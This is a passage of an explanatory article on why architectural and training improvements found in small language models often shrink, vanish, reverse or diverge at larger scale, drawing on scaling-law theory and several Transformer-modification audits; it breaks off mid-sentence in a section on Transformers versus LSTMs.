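# When machine-learning results from small models fail to hold at frontier scale

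## How small experiments are used to design large models

Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out as large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Before training one, developers must choose its architecture (how the network's layers are arranged), its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network as it learns), its training text, and many smaller settings. Together, these choices make up a training recipe. The direct way to choose between two recipes would be to train the full-size model with each and keep the better one. But training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips, and at that size developers can train it only once, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026).

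Developers therefore try their ideas on small models, keep what helps, and extrapolate. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) describe this as common practice in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, and name Chinchilla, PaLM and GPT-4 among the models developed this way. The practice depends on ideas that help small models also helping large ones. They often do, but in a fair number of documented cases the idea helped less at the larger size, had no effect, or made the larger model worse.

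### Parameters, tokens and loss

Small-scale experiments use models with a few million to a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text is split into tokens, which are often parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next, so it rises as that probability falls. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of e^3, or about 20, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

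Developers measure validation loss on text they kept out of training, and a lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. This loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A downstream benchmark instead tests a skill such as answering questions.

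Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, the batch size sets how much text goes into one update, and weight decay steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. To find out whether a change helps, researchers compare it with a baseline, the same model and recipe without the change. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) compares a 151-million-parameter model trained with weight decay to a baseline trained without it. The loss was 2.980 for the baseline and 2.952 with weight decay.

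Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a dense Transformer, the standard design in which every parameter works on every token, a good approximation is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction.

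Loss falls with size and data along a fairly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and it shrinks as the parameter count N grows. The third is the extra loss from training on too little text, and it shrinks as the amount of training text D grows. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training a set of models and fitting the curve to their losses.

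With a fixed compute budget, a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens, so one split between the two gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, whereas an earlier rule had favoured larger models. The usual choice is now about 20 tokens per parameter. If that ratio stays fixed, the number of parameters N grows as the square root of compute C, and the law reduces to a curve in compute alone, L = E + kC^(−α), where α = a/2 if the exponents a and b are equal.

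Such curves can predict well. Gadre and colleagues fitted theirs to five small runs that together used 2.4 × 10^19 operations. The largest of these models had 411 million parameters. The curves accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took more than 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

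A small drop in loss, such as from 2.980 to 2.952, can look trivial, so researchers usually restate it as a speedup. The speedup is the baseline's training compute divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. A speedup of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute.

Suppose that loss falls as C^(−0.05) in the range of interest. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Dividing a small percentage change in loss by the exponent gives the approximate change in compute, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. The exact figure depends on the direction of the comparison. The baseline needs 0.98^(−20), or about 1.5 times, its original compute to lower its loss by 2%, while a method that starts 2% ahead can match the baseline with a third less. At the same exponent, the 0.9% improvement from weight decay in Xiao's test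 corresponds to about a fifth of the training compute.

Converting a difference in loss into an equivalent difference in compute also magnifies errors. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds end at slightly different losses, and this spread is the noise floor. If the spread is half a percent, chance alone can look like a 10% speedup. The same gap in loss also corresponds to more and more compute as the loss approaches the irreducible loss E, because the curve flattens.

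Leading laboratories work with differences of this size. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the pretraining losses that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. They run from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a loss of 0.243, only 2.5% higher than Fable 5.2's.

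### The gap in scale

A model with 1.2 billion parameters might be trained on 23 billion tokens, close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter. This takes 6 × (1.2 × 10^9) × (23 × 10^9), or about 1.7 × 10^20, operations. Frontier scale, the size at which the leading laboratories train their main models, begins at roughly 10^25 operations and reaches 10^26 or more. A run of 10^26 operations uses about 600,000 times as much compute as the small model.

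Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said, according to 机器之心, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this count includes reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" means the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

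Published experiments rarely come near either figure. Xiao's largest runs used around 10^21 operations. Gadre and colleagues' 900-billion-token run used about 7.6 × 10^21, and 10^26 is about 13,000 times larger. Most public evidence on whether results hold at larger scale therefore compares small models with medium ones.

Laboratories seldom publish what failed at frontier scale. They usually keep even their models' training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 notes in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) only after weighing how much competitors could learn from them. A company that drops an optimizer after a bad run at 10^25 operations has even less reason to announce it, so outsiders cannot know how often that happens.

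### Shrinking, vanishing, reversing, diverging

A change that improves a small model can fail to hold up in a larger one in four ways. The gain may shrink, for example from a 2x speedup to 1.2x. It may vanish, so that the new method performs the same as the baseline. It may reverse, so that the new method performs worse. Or the run may diverge, with the loss or the gradients (the correction signals that drive training) growing without limit until training breaks down. Divergence, unlike the other three, may leave no usable model to compare with the baseline.

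Two invented loss curves show how the first three outcomes can be stages of a single process. The baseline follows L = 1.5 + (C/10^22)^(−0.10), and the new method follows L = 1.5 + (C/10^22)^(−0.08). The last column gives the speedup when the new method has that row's compute.

| Training compute | Baseline loss | New method's loss | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.012 | 3.589 | 6.3 |
| 10^20 | 3.085 | 2.945 | 2.5 |
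| 10^22 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 | 2.131 | 2.192 | 0.4 |
| 10^26 | 1.898 | 1.979 | 0.16 |

The curves cross at 10^22 operations. A team that stopped testing at 10^20 could accurately report a 2.5-fold speedup. At 10^26, however, the baseline could reach the same loss as the method with only 16% of the compute.

The cause is the small difference in exponents. If both curves had fallen with exponent 0.10, and the new method had only cut the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) by 5%, the speedup would have been about 1.7 at every scale, and a small experiment would have measured it correctly. Some real changes behave like this. When Gadre and colleagues raised the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to as many as 640, the curves shifted but kept nearly the same exponent.

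Exponents can also differ in the new method's favour. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, provide a 1.1-fold speedup at 10^20 operations and a 4-fold speedup at 10^25. A laboratory that judged by the small run alone might discard such a method.

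### When only one run is affordable

Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, produced crossovers in real experiments and named the phenomenon "scaling law crossover". In the simplest case, Xiao trained six-layer models of increasing width under two rules, one that kept the learning rate fixed and one that lowered it in proportion to width. Up to a width of 1,024, the two rules gave nearly the same loss, with the fixed rate perhaps slightly better. Beyond that width, lowering the rate gave a lower loss, and the gap grew as the models got wider.

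The fixed learning rate also caused the loss to spike early in training, before recovering, at a width of 3,072 and around 10^20 operations. A standard fix, normalising some of the signals inside the attention layers, removed the spike and improved the larger models. But the learning-rate rule was still wrong, and without the spike a researcher could easily have missed the error.

A second crossover involved muP, a widely used method for transferring hyperparameters from a small model to a larger one. With muP and a fixed weight decay, both tuned at a width of 512, smaller models did better than under a rule that reduced learning rate and weight decay as width grew, but larger models did worse. Xiao suggests this is probably because muP assumes a constant number of training tokens, whereas in these runs the number of tokens grew with the model.

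The third case has no known explanation. Xiao combined a different activation function in a wider layer, four times the weight decay, and a step that rescales the gradients before the optimizer uses them. At small scale, this combination lowered the loss and made the model less sensitive to the choice of learning rate, but it fell behind the baseline between 2 and 3 × 10^20 operations. The model with 1.2 billion parameters in the example above uses 1.7 × 10^20 operations, so a comparison at that budget would still have shown the combination ahead.

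Xiao fitted a power law to five runs of each recipe, up to 4 × 10^19 operations, and the fits predicted a crossover between 4 and 5 × 10^21, more than ten times too high. This does not necessarily conflict with the success of Gadre and colleagues, who were predicting the loss of a single recipe. Ranking two recipes whose losses differ by 1% requires predicting each loss with an error well below 1%. Xiao notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows accurate extrapolation over factors of 1,000 and even 10,000, but the conditions that made this possible remain unclear.

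Xiao expects crossovers to be hard to avoid. For every compute budget, a developer has to choose a width, depth, number of tokens, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Any rule for making these choices gives one curve of loss against compute. Unless the rule is the best possible at every budget, another rule can probably overtake it at some budget, and the rules in use are rough approximations.

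Poor scaling rules can lead researchers to reject a good idea because nobody tuned its settings for the larger size, or to accept a mediocre one because the baseline was weak. In older machine-learning research, they could address this by training several candidates at full size and comparing them on held-out data. For language models, the comparison that matters is at a scale where only one run is feasible, and Xiao found that neither curve fitting nor hyperparameter transfer was sufficient to replace it. Researchers are left to test at successively larger sizes, each requiring more compute, until a crossover appears or the evidence seems good enough to justify the full-size run.

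### The assumption behind every proxy model

König and colleagues put the problem in the language of causal inference. Write ψ for a training recipe, a for a change to it, and y for an outcome such as the loss. The effect of the change is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where E[…] now means an average and ∅ means no change. The developer wants τ for the full-size recipe. A small experiment measures it for a scaled-down recipe ψ′, in which the model is a stand-in, or proxy, for the large one. (A proxy model in the narrower sense is a small model trained to predict which choice will be best for a large one.) The inference from ψ′ to ψ rests on an assumption: either the effect is the same at both scales, or it changes in a way that the developer can predict. The best learning rate is an example of the predictable kind,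 since it usually falls as models grow.

Small runs alone cannot verify this assumption. More of them will reduce the noise and establish what the change does to small models, which König and colleagues call statistical and internal validity, respectively. Whether the finding extends to the large model is a question of external validity, which only larger runs can test directly. In the invented table, the speedup falls from 6.3 to 2.5 between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. It might keep falling or level off at 2. Repeating the runs in that range a hundred times would make the two figures more precise but would not show which will happen. Some abilities pose a harder problem still, because they appear only above a certain size and cannot be measured in smaller models.

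Two experiments can differ in more than scale. König and colleagues cite several groups who found that scaling laws for model and dataset size held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. They cite another group that found small models unreliable for choosing data once other training settings changed. Codebases also differ in their default settings and in how well tuned the baseline is, so an improvement can disappear in a second codebase even if the model size is the same.

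The metric used to compare models can also change. In figures reproduced by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) pretraining loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores worse on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks, 137 against 149. Kaplan uses this comparison to show that pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

A researcher can attribute a failure to scale only by keeping the code, data and metric fixed while increasing the compute. A test that needs less compute is to implement the same change in a different codebase, with the model near its original size, and see whether the gain remains.

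## Two audits of Transformer modifications, 2021 and 2026

Two teams have tested how often published improvements to the Transformer still help in a second codebase. A team at Google tested more than 40 changes in 2021, and a team at Tencent tested 19 newer ones in 2026. Each team tested every change in the same model, with the same data and settings. In both audits, most of the changes did not help. The Tencent team also retested twelve of its changes in a larger model.

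### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which lets a token collect information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's vector separately.

For attention, the model computes three vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, which gives a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores x₁, …, xₙ into weights:

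softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

A plain feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated layer replaces the first product with two products and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one scales the other. SwiGLU and GeGLU are gated layers that differ only in the smooth function they apply to the scaling product.

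A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, so a part f turns x into x + f(x). Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size, which keeps signals from growing out of control in a deep stack. Pre-Norm rescales the input of each part, giving x + f(Norm(x)), while Post-Norm rescales the sum, giving Norm(x + f(x)). *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pre-Norm trains more stably, but Post-Norm often gives a better model if training succeeds.

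### More than 40 changes in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had published many changes to the Transformer, but practitioners had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why by rebuilding more than 40 of them in the codebase of Google's T5 language model. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, split between an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

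The team trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens. They kept the data and hyperparameters the same and held either the parameter count or the number of operations close to the baseline's, with a few exceptions. Two variants also needed a different optimizer. After measuring the loss, they trained each model further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately trained each design to translate English into German. To estimate how much the loss varied between runs, they repeated the first eighth of training five times per variant. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

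Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Several of the changes that helped were small adjustments to one component. SwiGLU lowered the final loss from the baseline's 1.838 to 1.789 at the same training speed. RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization, lowered it to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster. Other gains had drawbacks. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 1.758 but had 1.1 billion parameters, about five times as many as the baseline. Most of the more ambitious redesigns did badly. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, finished at 1.863.

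The inventors of several of the successful changes, including the Switch Transformer, had developed them in the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. The team therefore conjectured that improvements may depend strongly on implementation details. They also considered other explanations, such as errors in their own code, and asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it. All six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct.

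They also tested whether the fixed hyperparameters had put the new methods at a disadvantage, using the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 settings they tried beat the original one. The best lowered the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. That setting cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, so it closed much of the gap by removing most of the repetition that made the method different. The test covered only one method, so others might have gained more from tuning.

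Loss imperfectly predicted results on the other tests. Transparent attention, which gives the decoder access to a mixture of encoder layers, had a loss only 2% above the baseline's, but it scored 54.3 on the SuperGLUE language-understanding benchmark, compared with the baseline's 71.7. Replacing the baseline's activation function with a smoother one, GeLU, left the loss unchanged at 1.838 but raised the SuperGLUE score to 75.8.

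This audit tested whether changes transfer between codebases and tasks, but not between model sizes, because every variant was built around the same 223-million-parameter model. The changes that failed did so without any increase in scale, so some failures that people attribute to scale may instead come from a change of codebase or task.

### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters

In May 2026, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the audit with a newer set of changes and a larger model. The paper's count of 20 methods includes the unmodified baseline, so it tested 19 changes.

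The baseline follows the design of Meta's Llama 2 and has 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers. Each run trained on 23 billion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. All variants used the same text, optimizer and learning rate, and their computation per step differed by at most 0.13%. The team ranked the variants by their average score on twelve downstream benchmarks rather than by loss. The benchmarks cover skills such as common-sense reasoning, school science and reading comprehension.

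Three baseline runs with different random seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. The team used this as the noise floor and expressed each result as

z = (score − 48.29) / 0.21,

the number of standard deviations between a variant and the baseline. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between.

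About one useless change in twenty will pass a threshold of two standard deviations by chance. That is acceptable for a single test, but with 19 tests of useless changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value (the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance) by the number of tests. A result counts only if the product is below 0.05. After this correction, two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant, as did five of the six deteriorations.

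The team then trained the baseline and twelve of the changes at 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, using the same settings and again about 23 billion tokens. The table shows each change's difference from the baseline in percentage points.

| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2B | Corrected p at 1.2B | Difference at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | 0.00015 | +0.95 |
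| HybridNorm | Combines Pre-Norm attention with Post-Norm feed-forward layers | +0.67 | 0.027 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | 0.23 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each part | +0.51 | 0.27 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Squares the activation and drops the gate | +0.49 | 0.35 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads hide tokens from others | +0.45 | 0.61 | +1.07 |
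| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines two changes | +0.34 | 1.00 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.23 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a second residual stream | −2.03 | < 0.001 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | < 0.001 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with text length | −6.21 | < 0.001 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Weighs each token independently | −16.12 | < 0.001 | −18.03 |

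Three of the 13 configurations diverged. Of the nine changes that finished training, seven still beat the baseline and two were still far below it. But the order of the seven changed. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rose from sixth to first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps but not which change will help most.

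The agreement in sign is weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be, because the team trained the 3B baseline only once and compared all seven improvers with that run. If the baseline scored low by chance, all seven gains would be overstated. The gains were all larger at 3B than at 1.2B, which is consistent with a low baseline. But the smallest was 0.93 points, more than four times the noise at 1.2B, so a low baseline probably does not fully explain the gains.

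The step in scale was also short, since the 3B runs took only about 2.5 times as much compute as the 1.2B runs.

### HybridNorm and Softpick under other formulas

HybridNorm failed at 3B in all three of Zhao and colleagues' training runs, each of which used a different seed. The runs broke down at steps 2,800, 2,900 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. Three failures so close together are unlikely to be bad luck. Zhao and colleagues blame the Post-Norm feed-forward layers, since earlier theoretical work had shown that Post-Norm becomes unstable as layers are added. The exact mechanism is less certain, because the gradients looked as healthy as the baseline's until just before each collapse.

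The version that failed also differs from the one Zhuo and colleagues recommend, which normalizes the queries, keys and values inside attention. They argue that this step keeps training stable. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary Pre-Norm there instead. Zhuo and colleagues had tried that variant at about 550 million parameters and found it slightly worse than the full method. They trained the full method without trouble in a 29-layer model of 543 million parameters, where pure Post-Norm failed, and in a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It is unknown whether the full method would train successfully at 3 billion parameters under the Tencent settings.

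Softpick has a similar complication. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and it often puts it on the first token. This habit goes along with extremely large values inside the network, which make models harder to compress. To avoid it, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed the weights

max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|,

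which are exactly zero for every token with a negative score.

At 340 million parameters, the final training loss with Softpick was within 0.004 of the loss with softmax. At 1.8 billion parameters, with the same settings, its loss was 0.12 higher, and the Softpick model did worse than the softmax model on every benchmark. The inventors suspect that inactive attention heads, which produce almost no output, are part of the problem. At the end of training, about 9% of heads were inactive in the smaller Softpick model, compared with 21% in the larger one. They suggest that longer training might help, since the share of inactive heads was still falling.

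Zhao and colleagues found a benefit at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, but their formula differed from the original. They computed max(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n, 0), where n is the number of tokens attended to. This sets every weight below the average to zero. Their version may well be better, but its success does not refute the inventors' finding that the original stopped working between 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

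### A small rise in loss and a collapse on benchmarks

Sigmoid attention gave the strangest result in the audit. Its validation loss was only slightly higher than the baseline's (2.547 against 2.489, a difference that Zhao and colleagues put at 2.4%), but its benchmark average fell 16 points, from 48.3% to 32.2%.

The method replaces softmax with the function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), applied to each score u separately, so the attention weights no longer have to sum to 1. On its own, this change makes the attention output too large at the start of training. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) fixed this by subtracting ln n from every score, where n is the length of the text in tokens, and they added a normalization layer for longer texts. With both measures, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the training loss of a softmax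 model and scored 59.6% on their benchmarks, against the softmax model's 59.0%.

Zhao and colleagues instead divided each weight by n. The two approaches give weights of a similar size at the start of training, but they diverge when a match is strong. The subtraction gives a weight of e^u/(e^u + n), which approaches 1 as the score u rises, while the division caps the weight at 1/n, or about 0.001 for the 1,024-token texts in the audit. Ramapuram and colleagues had already reported that the division performed poorly without a suitable starting bias and a further scaling step.

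The Tencent team attributes the benchmark collapse to the model's inability to focus on a single token. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero, and they report losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven benchmarks. These losses are too small to produce the reported average of 32%. Even if all eleven had fallen by 8 points, the average would have dropped by only about 11 points. Random guessing would score roughly 32% on these twelve benchmarks, most of which offer two to four answers, so the model must have lost far more than its ability to focus on a single token.

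It is odd for a model that predicts text almost as well as the baseline to do no better than chance on benchmarks. One possible reason is the n in the formula. The validation texts, like the training texts, were always 1,024 tokens long, but benchmark questions are usually much shorter. If the code sets n to the length of the current text, the model divides by a much smaller number on a benchmark than it did in training, and the attention output becomes several times too large. SSMax, whose formula also depends on n, shows a milder version of this pattern. Its loss was 3% above baseline and its benchmark average was 6 points lower. AttnRes, which does not depend on n, had a similar drop in its benchmark average, but its loss was 13% above baseline. The audit's Softpick formula also contains n, but only to set the cutoff for small weights. Scoring the benchmarks again with n fixed at 1,024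 would test this explanation.

If loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a model with sigmoid attention's 2.4% higher loss needs about 1.6 times the compute to match the baseline, which is a good reason to reject the change on loss alone. Zhao and colleagues understate this difference when they conclude that changes to attention need downstream tests because a ranking by loss would have placed sigmoid attention near the baseline.

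### How firm the conclusion is

Most changes failed to show a benefit in this audit, but the evidence about individual changes is weak, even for the two winners, HybridNorm and Softpick. The corrected p-values are calculated as if the standard deviation were exactly 0.21, but three runs cannot determine it that precisely. A t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, gives HybridNorm's single run at 1.2B a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. For Softpick's three runs, the team's own t-test gives 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 after correction (multiplying by 19), so neither result is significant. Under the t-test used for HybridNorm's single run, the failures of sigmoid attention, SSMax and AttnRes remain significant after correction.

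A strict threshold also misses real but modest gains. Zhao and colleagues put the smallest improvement they could distinguish from noise at about 0.5 points, and most methods had only one run. Some of the seven changes inside the noise band may therefore help a little. A gain of 0.3 points could be worth having if the change adds no overhead, but detecting it would take many more runs.

The team did not tune settings for individual methods, because the results would then have depended on how much tuning each one received. They accept that this disadvantages some methods. LayerScale, which multiplies each part's output by a learned factor that starts near zero, scored 0.9 points below the baseline, but its inventors had reported gains with settings chosen to suit it. The learning rate was also the same at 1.2B and 3B, although the best rate usually falls as models grow. A method that diverged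 at 3B might therefore have trained without diverging at a lower learning rate.

Hardware probably does not explain the overall results. When the team retrained the 1.2B baseline on Nvidia A100 chips, the benchmark average differed by only 0.01 points. They did not repeat the diverging 3B runs on the A100s, so the original chips may have contributed to those failures.

The team chose the 19 changes to cover the main parts of the Transformer and required each to have at least one published test at 500 million parameters or more, so they are not a random sample. AttnRes and hyper-connections had poor results at 1.2 billion parameters, but their inventors had reported benefits in much larger mixture-of-experts models. These findings could both be right, since a method may help only above a certain size.

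### Changes that became standard

The choice of baseline makes the record of published changes look worse than it is. The 2026 baseline already includes SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the changes that helped in 2021. Once a change succeeds this widely, it becomes part of the baseline and is no longer tested as a candidate. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka's survey of open models, last updated in April 2026, describes SwiGLU as having replaced older activation functions such as GELU.

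QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys before the model compares them, has also spread widely. Olmo 2 and 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Marin 32B use it, according to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), and the 3-billion-parameter model in *Instella* (2025) combines it with SwiGLU. Yet at 1.2B, QK-Norm's three runs gave an uncorrected p-value of 0.015, which was too high to pass after correction for 19 tests. At 3B, it had the second-largest gain. A developer who kept only the changes that passed at 1.2B would have dropped QK-Norm and kept HybridNorm, which then diverged.

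Developers add QK-Norm mainly to make training more stable, and a benchmark average from a small model that trains smoothly anyway captures little of that benefit. *Cracks in the Foundation* confirms an earlier finding that QK-Norm can limit how well a model handles long texts. A benchmark average can also miss this drawback when the model is trained on short sequences, and Zhao and colleagues used sequences of only 1,024 tokens.

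## Architectures whose ranking changes as models grow

Neither audit covered a wide range of model sizes. Several members of the Google team behind the 2021 audit also worked on a study that did, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022). It included more than 100 models across ten architectures, ranging from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Only the mixture-of-experts models had far more than 3 billion.

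### Ten architectures, one slope each

The team used the same T5 codebase as the 2021 audit. They pretrained every model for 524,288 steps on the same web text, so the large models trained on no more text than the small ones. As in the audit, they then measured each model's loss and fine-tuned it on language tasks.

The researchers plotted each architecture's performance against the operations needed for one pass through the network, and fitted a straight line. A steeper line means the architecture gains more from extra compute. When performance was measured by loss, the standard Transformer had the steepest line, with a slope of 0.54. Among its close variants, a Transformer with gated feed-forward layers came next at 0.49, and the Evolved Transformer had 0.44. LConv, which replaces attention with a weighted average over neighbouring tokens, had 0.32. The Performer, which approximates attention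 using compute that grows only in proportion to text length, had 0.25.

The table gives the loss, followed by the SuperGLUE score.

| Approximate parameters | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | LConv | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 million | 2.47 / 56.9 | 2.45 / 57.1 | 2.50 / 51.3 | 2.88 / 48.8 |
| 60–79 million | 2.02 / 65.3 | 2.04 / 66.2 | 2.10 / 59.9 | 2.44 / 51.1 |
| 210–224 million | 1.75 / 74.0 | 1.79 / 70.5 | 1.95 / 63.6 | 2.23 / 53.4 |
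| 0.7–1.0 billion | 1.61 / 78.3 | 1.62 / 77.1 | 1.76 / 65.6 | 2.16 / 52.4 |
| 2.2–2.9 billion | 1.49 / 81.5 | 1.55 / 78.3 | 1.75 / 64.1 | not trained |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead on both measures at the smallest size and still ahead on SuperGLUE at the next. From about 220 million parameters upward, it was behind on both. The 2021 audit also found it behind the baseline at 223 million.

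LConv fell much further behind. At 17 million parameters its loss was only 0.03 above the Transformer's, but at the largest size the gap was 0.26. The 2.3-billion-parameter LConv used almost seven times the compute of the 223-million-parameter Transformer and only matched its loss. A researcher who compared losses only at the smallest size would have judged the two designs roughly equal. The Performer's gap also widened, from 0.41 to 0.55, but it was so far behind at the smallest size that the researcher would have rejected it anyway.

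### Equal loss, unequal skill

Three of the models reached a loss of 1.61. The standard Transformer reached it with 738 million parameters and scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence in its higher layers, needed 2.9 billion parameters and scored 68.0. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the encoder with a simpler learned mixing of positions, also needed 2.9 billion and scored 58.9.

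Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE tasks generally require the encoder to relate different parts of the input to each other, which convolutional models are poorly equipped to do. A model can predict text fairly well without this ability, so lacking it barely raises the loss.

ALBERT saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer. As its compute rose about ninefold, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1. The researchers' version also shared parameters between encoder and decoder, which they think may partly explain the problem.

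### Doubts about the slopes

Some benchmark scores are erratic. The gated Transformer scored 74.5 on SuperGLUE at 248 million parameters, 74.3 at 748 million and 82.9 at 2.85 billion, although its loss fell steadily. Differences of three or four points between single models are therefore weak evidence. The case against the Evolved Transformer is stronger because it fell behind on loss as well.

The compute figures for the largest models also look unreliable. One variant, the Mixture of Softmaxes, changes only the final layer, which produces the word probabilities. Up to about 800 million parameters, it used almost the same compute as the standard Transformer. At 2.9 billion, the variant is listed at 112 trillion operations per pass and the standard model at 63.8 trillion, yet the two trained at nearly the same speed (1.2 and 1.3 steps per second). If the lower figure is a mistake, the standard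 Transformer's reported slope is too steep, and its lead over similar architectures may not be real. Such a mistake would not as easily explain the much lower slopes of LConv and the Performer.

The experiment also trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas a modern scaling study would increase the data along with the model size. The team scaled each design as well as they could, but they accept that other settings might have prevented some of the failures.

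The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a scaling slope of 0.23, the second lowest of all the architectures compared. This was partly because its 29.6-billion-parameter version had a worse loss (1.62) than its 3.9-billion-parameter version (1.56). Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled the largest version badly. Later work found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with compute, so rejecting the architecture because of its low slope would have been a mistake.

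### The Transformer and the LSTM

Before the Transformer, many leading language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) measured how the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with compute.

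They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text with the same tokenizer. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, by trying eight values at each of eleven widths in short runs. Each full run then used 40 tokens per parameter, double the usual ratio, to make sure that no model stopped before reaching its most efficient point. For each architecture the team kept the lowest loss that any model had reached at each compute budget, and fitted a power law to those points:

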